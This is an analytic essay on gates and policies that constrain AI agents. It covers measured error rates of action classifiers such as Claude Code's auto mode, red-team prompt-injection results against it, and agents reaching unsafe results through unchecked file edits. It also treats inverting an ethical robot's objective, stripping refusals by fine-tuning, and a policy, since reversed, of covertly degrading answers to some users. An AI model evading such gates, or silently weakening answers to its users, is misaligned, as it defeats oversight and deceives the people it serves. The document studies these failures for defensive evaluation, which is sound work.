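The tuned gate missed six of the 176 harmful tasks. In one of them, the user told the agent to search a clinic's email for people seeking illegitimate prescriptions and to confirm the ones who had paid. The gate classified this as a fraud investigation. Watson and colleagues think it may have missed the second half of the request because it had no list of the agent's tools and so didn't account for the agent's ability to send email.

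### AEGIS and the attacks it was built for

In Yuan and colleagues' own tests, AEGIS, the gate that compares each tool call with 22 known attack patterns, blocked all 48 attacks before they could do anything. It wrongly flagged six harmless database queries, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. Its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and it made 99% of decisions within about 23 milliseconds, while a language model commonly takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

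Yuan and colleagues took the attacks from published lists of known techniques and sorted them into seven categories that largely match the gate's own. The test therefore shows that the patterns do what their writers intended, and reveals little about attacks the writers hadn't thought of. Even with a random sample of attacks, 48 would be a small number. A gate that missed 6% of all attacks would still block 48 in a row about one time in 20:

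0.94⁴⁸ ≈ 5%

Yuan and colleagues accept that new kinds of attack may get past AEGIS. The attacks they tested were mostly technical, such as database commands hidden in a customer's comment. AEGIS would presumably allow a search for a woman's address by name, which contains no such command.

### Auto mode compared with people

The most varied evidence about an action gate concerns Claude Code's auto mode, whose classifier checks whether a tool call goes beyond what the user authorised. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

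Anthropic published the first error rates in March 2026. The false-positive rate was 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls made by its own employees' agents. The false-negative rate was 17% on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached and someone had either denied the action or flagged it later. That is only nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. The gate missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders.

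In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger correctly but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history, but the classifier could accept the remark as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

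Whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative, which for most users is reading each permission prompt themselves. They approve about 97% of these prompts, though that figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most prompts concern safe actions.

In August, Anthropic reported an experiment that directly tested whether people approve permission prompts carelessly. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what it described as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

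The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times, or 89%. The overlap is striking:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester allowed** | 800 | 110 |

If people and auto mode had both reviewed every command, and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode did alone. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the gate's block rate stayed flat.

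The comparison probably overstates the gate's advantage somewhat. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and an engineer who could lose a production database might read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. But the gap was 75 percentage points, so reviewers could be much more careful and still do worse than the gate. The decline over a session is also likely in anyone who approves dozens of harmless prompts in a row.

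Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, and people who prefer manual approval may do riskier work, so the gate may not account for the whole difference.

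### Attacks on auto mode

Apollo Research, an outside company that evaluates AI systems, also tested the gate by inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then retested it, partly on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The miss rate across the shared and withheld attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising examples.

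Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, running each ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with no gate, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about gates. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Codex's automatic review switched on.

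*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes injection attacks by a researcher named Rehberger against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. The attacks succeeded in three or four runs out of five, soon after Anthropic published the perfect score.

### When the user's instruction is ambiguous

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on instructions that an honest user might give but an agent could easily misapply. They wrote 128 prompts about four routine chores: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting stale files. They varied how specific the wording was, how many items it might cover and how much damage a mistake would do. Each prompt had a list of the items the user had authorised, and similar items belonging to other people were close by.

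The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model compared each with the list, and a person who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 44. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, a false-negative rate of 81%, and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones, or 20%.

Part of the problem was that many of these actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder, which in this test held the files listing the cluster's jobs and stored data. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting an object, it sometimes edited those files instead. It made 93 such edits, of which 51 were unsafe, and all 51 went through. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was just using the tool available, not trying to evade the gate.

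Of the 91 unsafe actions that the classifier did check, it allowed 64, or 70.3%. The two routes together give the headline figure:

(51/142 × 100%) + (91/142 × 70.3%) ≈ 81%

The first term, the share of unsafe actions that never reached the classifier, is about 36%. Even a perfect classifier would therefore have let through more than a third of the unsafe actions in this test. This term measures how often the system failed to meet the reference monitor's second requirement, that every action must pass through the check.

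The gate was more cautious when the stakes were higher, but not much more accurate. In chores that affected shared or production systems, it missed 75% of unsafe actions and wrongly blocked 35% of safe ones, compared with 88% and 9% in lower-stakes chores. Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely only slightly, from 29.7% with no gate to 32.8%. Restarting services was the only chore that improved, from 43.8% to 59.4%. Results for branches and jobs stayed the same, and results for stale files got slightly worse.

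A command can have harmful effects that are not apparent from its text, even when it is exactly what the user requested. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed such a command. In one, a deployment program also overwrote a source file, and in the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The paper's own gate first runs a command in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and gives the judge a short report of what changed. Using these reports, the gate blocked both commands, and the agent then found a safe way to do the job.

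### How the same gate can miss 6% and 81%

A false-negative rate depends on both the gate and the dangerous actions the testers chose, so these results can differ without contradicting each other.

| Test | Where the danger came from | Dangerous actions | Share that auto mode missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, generated data leaks | Software wrote attempts to send out data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | The experiment substituted a clearly dangerous command | 1,053 | 11% |
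| Anthropic, real overreach | An agent went beyond an employee's request | 52 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, checked actions | An agent misapplied an ambiguous request | 91 | 70.3% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | The same, including unchecked file edits | 142 | 81% |

Sending a password file to an unknown website is dangerous whatever the user wanted, so a classifier can detect it from the command. Cancelling a colleague's job looks exactly like cancelling one's own, and the classifier can only tell them apart if it has information about who owns the job. Auto mode withholds tool results from its classifier, and these may include the list that shows the owner. Ji and colleagues filled their benchmark with cases of this kind and say that their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also tested a version of auto mode from before Anthropic strengthened it over the summer.

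The relevant figure for an engineer deciding whether to leave an agent running overnight depends on the work. About 17% is a reasonable guess for a project with its own files and few shared resources. On a shared cluster, with instructions like "clean up the old jobs", 81% may be closer.

None of the figures applies to an operator worried about stalkers. In every row of the table, the danger came from an agent's mistake or from the experimenters, and gates were judged by how well they protected the user's wishes or property. The analysis of real sessions could have included malicious users, but it was designed to compare only harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and misuse usually consists of harm that the user requests directly.

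Researchers could test the gate without much difficulty by running AgentHarm's tasks, along with their harmless versions, through auto mode with an underlying model that refuses almost nothing. Nearly every block would then come from the gate. The gate would probably do well on tasks that break its rules against leaking data or damaging shared systems. It might do badly on the harassment tasks, because the user explicitly requests every step.

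### One changed line in an ethical robot

All of these tests assume that whoever runs the gate wants it to work. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) examines what happens when that person doesn't want it to work.

The experiment used two small humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a human. The "human" had to walk to one of two buttons but was not told which brought a reward and which a penalty. The second robot had this information, along with an "Ethical Layer", a program that repeatedly listed five possible actions for the robot (do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button), predicted where both robots would end up after each, and chose the action with the best predicted outcome.

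To score an outcome, the program calculated a value q for each robot, which rose with its final distance d from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

It then combined the two values into a total. Write q_human for the "human's" value and q_robot for the assistant's own. Vanderelst and Winfield ran the experiment with three versions of one line of code:

| Version | Total score | What the robot did |
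|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_human | Waved and pointed to the right button when the "human" headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | q_robot | Went to the right button itself, whatever the "human" did |
| Aggressive | −q_human | Pointed to the wrong button when the "human" headed for the right one |

Creating the aggressive version required adding only a minus sign to the program. The rest of the code, including the part that predicted what the "human" would do, worked equally well in all three versions, because a machine has to predict what will hurt someone in order to prevent it. This was a simple laboratory demonstration with a handful of trials, but it was enough to show that such a change is possible.

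Checking the program more rigorously wouldn't solve this, because the aggressive robot could pass the check. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a formal check that a similar layer always acts on its priorities, and states that the system assumes someone else has already chosen suitable ones.

The superego agent gave a closely similar result with rules written in plain English. Its developers planted an odd rule in a constitution, telling the gate to override users' requests on a certain topic and have the agent write a poem about trees. The gate obeyed at first, but after repeated attempts it began to treat the rule as suspicious and refused. When the developers edited the Universal Ethical Floor to permit such overrides, the gate immediately stopped resisting. Watson and colleagues present the gate's suspicion as promising, but people with access to the floor could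 remove it.

A gate that can only block actions is less dangerous in the wrong hands than the layer in Vanderelst and Winfield's robot, which also chose actions. If a hostile operator reversed the profile agent's query gate, the agent would refuse process servers and help stalkers, but it would help stalkers no more than an agent with no gate. The superego can also propose alternative plans, which gives whoever writes its rules more power over the agent. A gate that logs who is looking for whom creates records that its operator could abuse without changing the gate's code.

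Who controls the rules therefore matters as much as the error rates. When a company runs the gate on its own servers, a stalker can't edit it, but the people he is looking for have to trust the company. When he runs an open-weight model on his home computer, he can edit the gate himself. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shutting it down if the check failed, but thought this unlikely to deter a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineering alone couldn't prevent such misuse and that governments would have to pass laws holding people, rather than robots, responsible.

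## Engineering costs of enforcing refusals inside the agent

An operator that controls its own rules still has to decide where to enforce them. Suppose the profile agent's operator wants to block searches for home addresses unless the user has a court case. It could put the rule in the interface, meaning the website or app and its system prompt (the standing instructions the app sends to the model with each conversation). It could run a separate filter over the model's input and output text. It could train the model to refuse, which stores the refusal in its weights, or install an action gate between the model and its search tools.

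The weights and the action gate are inside the agent, so they can stop a task that has already begun. Building them is harder than adding a line to a system prompt.

| | Interface | Separate filter | Model weights | Action gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context available | The user's message and account | The text that the operator sends to it | The whole conversation and the tool results | The proposed tool call and whatever else the designer supplies |
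| Coverage | One website or app | All traffic that passes through the filter | Every product that uses the model | Every tool call that passes through the gate, but no answers from the model's memory |
| Delay | Almost none | Small, if it works while the model writes | None, unless the model reasons about the rule first | A pause before each tool call |
| Computing cost | A few extra tokens | Slight to substantial | High in training, then almost nothing | A fraction of a cent to several dollars for a long session |
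| Time to change a rule | Minutes | Minutes for a threshold, longer for retraining | Usually until the next model | Minutes for a written rule |
| Ease of audit | Easy to read, but the model may not comply | Good records of scores, little explanation | Possible only through testing | Easy for fixed rules, harder for a judge model |
| Ease of removal | Use a different interface | Run the model without it | Train the model further | Run the agent without it |
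| Notice to the user | Whatever the app displays | Whatever the operator chooses | The model's own explanation | A reason, which usually goes to the agent first |

### Context and coverage

The interface usually has the user's account details, because people log in there, but it can't track the agent's later actions. The model has access to those actions but can't confirm the user's identity. An action gate can have almost any of this information if its designer connects it to the right sources. In Google's gate, each request carries a token that identifies the agent but not the person using it, and the gateway uses the token to find the rules for that agent. Google Cloud leaves rules that depend on a person's role, such as approval limits for employees, to a separate access control.

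A rule in the interface applies only to people who use that interface. Most AI companies also sell access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests directly to the model. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic found in testing that it handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic largely fixed this by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. Apps that other companies build on the API don't use that prompt, so their developers would have to write a similar one.

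It can be hard to tell afterwards which safeguards were active. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI services before the US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers to these questions was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

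These were errors rather than misuse, but safeguards against either can depend on the interface. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (API). That is plausible, since in an older account of its election safeguards, Anthropic listed changes to prompts on claude.ai, but for the API it listed audits of how customers used the model. However, the nonprofit told NPR that it had got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the interface explains little of Claude's error rate, and the website's safeguards weren't preventing these errors either.

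In Anthropic's own election tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms, respectively. Anthropic took this as a sign that users were consistently reaching current information. A search makes a current answer more likely, but the model can still pick an outdated page or misread a good one, so testing whether a safeguard switches on is a poor substitute for testing the answers.

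An operator can avoid gaps between interfaces by placing a control behind all of them. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 check requests from both its apps and the API. Google's gate can apply the same rules to agents that run on Gemini, Claude, OpenAI's models or a model on the customer's own servers, but the customer has to configure the gateway for each API its agents call. If a developer connects an agent to a new model and nobody updates the configuration, the new model's tool calls could go unchecked.

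A trained refusal comes with the model, so it needs no such configuration. It has the broadest coverage of the four, at least until somebody alters the model.

### What each check costs

Microsoft's Decision-1, the model that answers fixed questions about each proposed action, is built to be fast and cheap. Microsoft gives a median delay of about 85 milliseconds when the agent runs in the same cloud region, and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. Suppose the profile agent makes 200 tool calls one after another, and each check sends 600 tokens to the model:

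- Delay: 200 × 0.085 seconds = 17 seconds.
- Cost: 200 × 600 × $0.042 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.005, or half a cent.

Microsoft reports that 95% of checks finish within 125 milliseconds. Even if every check took that long, 200 checks would take only 25 seconds in total. An agent that runs several searches in parallel would wait less, because the checks would overlap.

Using a full language model as the judge costs much more. According to The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at launch. If it read the same 600 tokens and wrote 100 tokens of reasoning for each check, the 200 checks would cost $1.20 for input and $1.00 for output. Microsoft estimates that a second language model adds seconds to each decision, so the example below assumes three seconds. The table also includes AEGIS, the gate that compares tool calls with fixed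 patterns, at the median delay its developers measured.

| Gate | Delay for 200 checks | Cost for 200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns (AEGIS) | 1.7 seconds | Almost nothing |
| Decision-1 | 17 seconds | $0.005 |
| Full language model at Fable 5's prices | 10 minutes | $2.20 |

Chen and colleagues' profiling agent needed up to ten minutes and less than $3 per person. If a similar agent made 200 calls, checking them with Decision-1 would add about 3% to the time and almost nothing to the cost, while using the full model would roughly double the time and nearly double the cost. The full model could still be worthwhile for a few dangerous actions, since it may detect harm that a smaller one misses. An operator could have Decision-1 check every call and send only the uncertain ones to the larger model.

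The half-cent figure also depends on giving the judge very little to read. A gate that is meant to catch decomposition needs the history of the session, and that history grows with every step. If each step adds 500 tokens and the judge rereads everything each time, 200 checks require:

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 500 × 200 × 201 ÷ 2 ≈ 10 million tokens

This comes to 42 cents at Decision-1's price, assuming the model accepts inputs that long, and about $100 at Fable 5's. Many providers charge less for text that a model has already processed, which would reduce the cost. The operator could also keep a short running summary instead of the full history, but the summary might omit a harmless-looking question that mattered, so the model could miss some of what the full history was meant to reveal.

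Anthropic's work on classifiers showed that separate filters have become much cheaper. Trained refusals cost almost nothing to use and can save money, because an agent stops consuming tokens when it declines a task. Most of their cost comes earlier, when the developer collects examples and trains the model. An operator that only rents the model can't do this itself.

### Waiting for text and waiting for people

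Turning off streaming can delay a reply more than the judge does. Google's gate doesn't evaluate streamed responses, as Pogorelec reported, so a customer who wants every tool call checked has to turn streaming off. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, the user would wait ten seconds to see any of a 500-token reply. With streaming, the first words would appear almost at once. In a chat, that wait would be far more noticeable than Decision-1's 85 milliseconds.

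People take even longer to review actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a gate that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built before Claude Code had one. A small model approved about 90% of actions automatically, and the gate sent the sensitive ones to a person on Slack. A gate like this would produce about 20 review requests in 200 tool calls. If each took 30 seconds, the reviews would add ten minutes, as much as the full language model adds in the example, and the delay would be much longer if the reviewer was away. The engineer dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode.

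Anthropic's main selling point for auto mode is the human time it saves. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This is the company's own account, and longer uninterrupted work isn't necessarily better work, but the time saved explains why customers accept a pause before many of the agent's actions.

False positives also add delay. If a gate wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode in March, a session of 200 checked calls will contain 0.8 wrong blocks on average. If a person needs a minute to resolve each one, that adds 48 seconds per session, nearly three times as long as all of Decision-1's checks take. An agent could therefore finish sooner with a slower gate that has fewer false positives. Auto mode reduces this delay by having the agent look for another method first, so many of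 the wrong blocks never reach a person.

### Changing and auditing the rules

When Anthropic released Fable 5, how quickly it could change a rule depended on where the rule was. It could improve the answers about self-harm on claude.ai by editing the system prompt, but it left the corresponding changes in training to "future releases". Within two days of the launch, it changed how one of its classifier-based safeguards behaved.

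Operators can change the rules for an action gate just as quickly. Google Cloud lets administrators rewrite them without redeploying the agent, which helps when an operator has just discovered a new form of misuse. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, an engineer configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands outright in their settings and let the classifier judge the rest.

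Quick changes leave little time for testing. Anthropic writes that it "prioritized robustness and coverage" in Fable 5's classifiers to launch sooner, and planned to make them more precise afterwards. This meant accepting more false positives at first, and much of the burden of the earlier release fell on users whose requests were wrongly flagged. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

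An auditor can check a fixed rule by reading it and running the same input again. A rule in plain English is just as easy to read, but the auditor can't be sure how a judge model will apply it. Microsoft argues that a probability such as 0.94 is easier to log and audit than the word "probably". A number does make it easier to find every action that narrowly passed, although an auditor can't tell from the number why the model chose it. Trained refusals are the hardest to inspect because nobody can read the rule in the weights. An auditor has to send the model many requests and infer the rule from its answers.

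Someone has to interpret the records, even when they are good. Gusto, a company that sells software to small businesses, found that about 10% of its Claude Code session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a denial by auto mode. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure alone can't show that, because it includes both correct and mistaken denials. Gusto would have to review a sample of the denials to estimate what share were mistaken, and a sample of the approvals to find actions the gate should have blocked.

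### Removing a control

How easily someone can remove a control depends on their role. Ansari distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the company that deploys it, the person who uses it, and anyone who trains it further or builds an agent around it. Any of them may be an adversary, with low, medium or high capability. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor AI use, verify claims about it or enforce rules on it. Fifteen use technology already in commercial use, but Ansari considers them ready only if the deploying company cooperates and the user has no more than medium capability. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

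These ratings are structured judgments, not test results. Ansari assigned them alone, and a second person independently rated seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. The distinction between roles is more useful than the individual scores because it explains how the same control can be strong against a customer and worthless against the company that hosts the model.

Ansari notes that platform controls can survive fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). For an open-weight model, whether they do depends on where it runs. Suppose the stalker rents a cloud company's computers and fine-tunes a model there until it stops refusing. If the company serves the model through its own platform, it can still filter his requests, require a check before each tool call and close his account. If he downloads the model and runs it at home, he can leave out the filter and the gate, and no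 company receives his requests.

A stalker who removes the refusals from an open-weight model still needs information about his target, and the model can't supply an address it never learned. A company that sells property records can put a gate on its database that requires a case number from everyone. The gate works the same way whichever model sends the query, and the stalker can't remove it by altering his own software. Controls on tools and data are therefore more durable for open-weight models than anything shipped with the model. They offer little protection when the same records are free on a public website or someone has already copied the database.

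Closed models can lose their outer controls too. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a version for selected partners, but separate classifiers restrict what Fable 5 will do. Anthropic judged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching the model's biological capabilities without these safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. The thief would get any trained refusals along with the weights, but not the classifiers, and could then remove the refusals through fine-tuning, as with an open-weight model.

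### Limits without notice

When Fable 5 hands a flagged request to an older Claude Opus model in one of Anthropic's apps, the app tells the user which model answered. The API by default blocks the request and returns a category that explains the refusal, though a developer can arrange for another model to answer. Someone using another company's app may therefore learn about the block only if that company displays it.

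At launch, Anthropic treated one subject differently. The classifiers also looked for work on frontier AI development, and for this subject the user would get no notice. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes "a huge outcry" over the policy. Anthropic has since replaced the original passage in its system card, but Willison quoted it at the time. Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model. Anthropic would instead make its answers less effective by these methods, among others:

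- changing the prompt before the model read it;
- adding "steering vectors", sets of numbers that shift the model's internal activations and so its behaviour;
- using a small amount of additional training that alters few of the model's parameters.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering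 others, which would increase its power over them. A notice on each restricted answer would address Lambert's complaint about secrecy, but Anthropic would still have the advantage Howard objected to.

Anthropic's stated reason for the classifiers was that Fable 5 could help other developers build powerful systems that pose similar risks but lack similar safeguards. It acknowledged that it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing this rule with classifiers would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". The classifiers were meant to cover a narrow range of work, such as pretraining pipelines and AI chip design, and leave most AI research unaffected.

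This is a reasonable case for enforcing a usage policy with more than a written rule, because a company that ignores the terms won't stop on its own. Enforcement also benefits Anthropic by protecting it from competitors. But the argument doesn't require hiding the restriction from the people it affects.

The best general argument for silently weakening an answer instead of refusing is that a visible refusal alerts a determined misuser, who can then reword the request or switch tools. A slightly worse answer may waste his time, but an honest user whose request is misclassified loses the same time without knowing why. An engineer may spend days debugging code that the safeguard made worse, and the company won't hear the complaint that would have exposed its mistake. Outside testers would also be unable to distinguish a weakness in the model from a limit someone had placed on it.

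The same policy would be worse in the profile agent. If it returned "no address found" whenever its gate suspected stalking, a stalker might give up, but a process server mistaken for one could tell a court that she had searched properly and found nothing. A refusal would at least prompt her to try another source. Agents that covertly act against their users also create wider problems of trust.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the launch. It told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible. The company's changelog confirms the change. By June 11, the system card described a fallback to an Opus model for AI development, as for the other restricted subjects. The restriction remained, which disappointed Willison, who wanted Anthropic to drop the category. Anthropic also warned that users might get more false positives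 while it refined the classifiers, but they would now be able to notice and report them.

### Verified access

An operator can't tell from a request alone who sent it, wherever the gate is. In a verified-access programme, applicants separately provide evidence of their identity, profession or intended use. After checking it, the operator attaches a permission to the account, and the filter or gate applies different rules to that account.

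Anthropic uses this approach for its most capable models. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and at launch only vetted partners that defend critical software could use it. Anthropic was also preparing to open the model's biological capabilities to vetted users with specific beneficial purposes. In September it released the next version the same way, as Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 with a different level of safeguards.

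Fable 5's additional classifiers are separate from its weights, so Anthropic can leave them off for a trusted partner without training another model. But a refusal trained into the model applies to everyone, including approved researchers, unless the developer makes a second version or teaches the model to respond to a verified permission.

Governments and researchers have considered similar checks for companies that rent large amounts of computing power. Ansari explains that these "know your customer" proposals usually concern a few identifiable customers with long training jobs. Requests to a finished model are far more numerous, and software often generates them. Nobody could investigate each one, so it makes more sense to verify the account once and have the gate check the account's permission on each request. Ansari adds that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy more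 than monitoring training runs does.

Verification would also help against a stalker who spreads his questions over several accounts. If every account belonged to a verified person, the operator could combine the histories of his accounts unless he borrowed or stole other people's identities. He could still take one of his questions to a competitor.

However, verifying a user's identity doesn't establish their purpose. A process server with a genuine licence might be looking for his own former wife. The operator could also require a case number for each search and keep a record that lets investigators trace an address back to the account that requested it. The operator would have to secure that record and the identity documents, since both would be sensitive.

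The cost of verification also falls unevenly. If verifying a user took $40 of staff time, it would add only eight cents per search for a process server who makes 500 searches a year. For someone who needs a single search to return a found wallet, it would add the full $40, probably more than the wallet's contents are worth.

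## Surveys, user studies and enforcement records on usage policies and disclaimers

Most people who use an AI agent never go through verification. They accept the terms when they open an account, and the agent may add a warning to some answers. The terms and warnings don't block requests, but they could reduce misuse by changing what people ask for or by giving the company grounds to act against an account later. There is little evidence that they change what people ask for, while companies have published a good deal about the accounts they close.

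### What the policies prohibit

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the usage policies of 30 AI developers as of April 2024. Klyman read each policy line by line and identified 127 categories of prohibited use. Anthropic's policy listed 69 of them, while that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates listed six. Twenty-six policies explicitly prohibited harassment or abuse and 21 prohibited violations of privacy, but only seven mentioned surveillance.

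These counts understate what the policies cover, because Klyman recorded a category only when a policy used nearly identical language. All 30 policies also prohibited content that breaks the law, so a policy that never mentions stalking may still forbid it wherever stalking is a crime.

Developers of open-weight models prohibited 24.5 uses on average, compared with 20 for developers of closed models, even though open-weight developers usually can't monitor what people do with a downloaded copy. Klyman suggests that a long list of prohibited uses may be less of a burden for them because they can't enforce it against individuals. Many of them also reuse standard licences that come with long lists.

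Written rules, like other controls, can be too broad. Meta's Llama 2 policy prohibited uses related to operating heavy machinery if they risked injury or death, but it didn't define heavy machinery. Klyman points out that the rule could plausibly cover a robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands. If nobody enforces such a rule, it mostly burdens those who take it seriously, such as a company with cautious lawyers.

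The two policies most relevant to the profile agent are newer. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents. It forbids compiling dossiers on people "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". The stalker and the process server ask identical questions, so no classifier could tell them apart from the questions alone. On paper, this rule separates them because it refers to the user's purpose, but the company doesn't know that purpose when the request arrives.

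OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. An operator could check for authorisation without knowing why the user wants the information. Read strictly, though, the rule might also exclude process servers, since few people would authorise a stranger to find them and serve them with a lawsuit. Whether it does depends largely on whether an address in public property records counts as private.

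Usage policies also influence technical controls. Klyman describes how developers remove prohibited content from training data and train models to refuse requests that would break their policies. They are less likely to do this for uses that few policies mention, so a rule against an unusual kind of misuse may have no trained refusal to support it. Conversely, Anthropic tells users that a real-time block does not by itself mean they have broken the policy.

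### Who reads the terms

A rule can't guide someone who doesn't know it exists. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Sovern reports on a consumer-law blog that the participants were undergraduates in a communications class.

The sign-up process included a privacy policy that would have taken about half an hour to read at normal speed, and terms of service that would have taken 15 to 17 minutes. A "quick join" button let participants skip the privacy policy, and 74% used it. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone had to view the terms of service, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, long enough to read about a twentieth of the text.

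NameDrop's terms allowed it to share data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Even so, 93% of participants agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses. The few who declined had spent about 90 seconds longer reading than those who agreed.

The result extends beyond students. *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports a similar experiment with 500 people aged 50 and over. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney or another spare organ, and 83% accepted.

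Both experiments used a made-up service and clauses that would have hurt the reader. A rule against stalking protects somebody else, so the reader has even less reason to look for it. But people don't need to read the terms to know that stalking is wrong, so the experiments are better evidence about rules that an honest person might not guess, such as OpenAI's ban on using its models to help train competing ones.

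Companies are more likely than individuals to read the terms, because they employ people to do it. For example, a process-serving firm that wanted to use the profile agent would probably have a lawyer check the terms, but a stalker wouldn't. Klyman expects usage policies to influence corporate customers, who want to avoid legal risk, but thinks they are unlikely to fundamentally change how the average individual behaves. This argument is based on incentives, not measurements, but it fits the experiments.

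### Medical warnings have become rare

A disclaimer is more likely to be read than the terms of service because it appears next to the answer. But models now give fewer disclaimers, at least on medical questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 0.97% for models released in 2025.

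The researchers collected 500 questions like those patients type into search engines, divided equally among five subjects, including mental health, emergencies and drug interactions. Between February and April 2025, they put each question to every model three times through its API. They then searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional or was unqualified to give medical advice, and reviewed the results by hand. Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer, so an answer telling the patient to go straight to hospital could still be recorded as having none.

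| Models' release year | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | One model, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| 2023 | 12.4% | Three models, from 6% to 16.5% |
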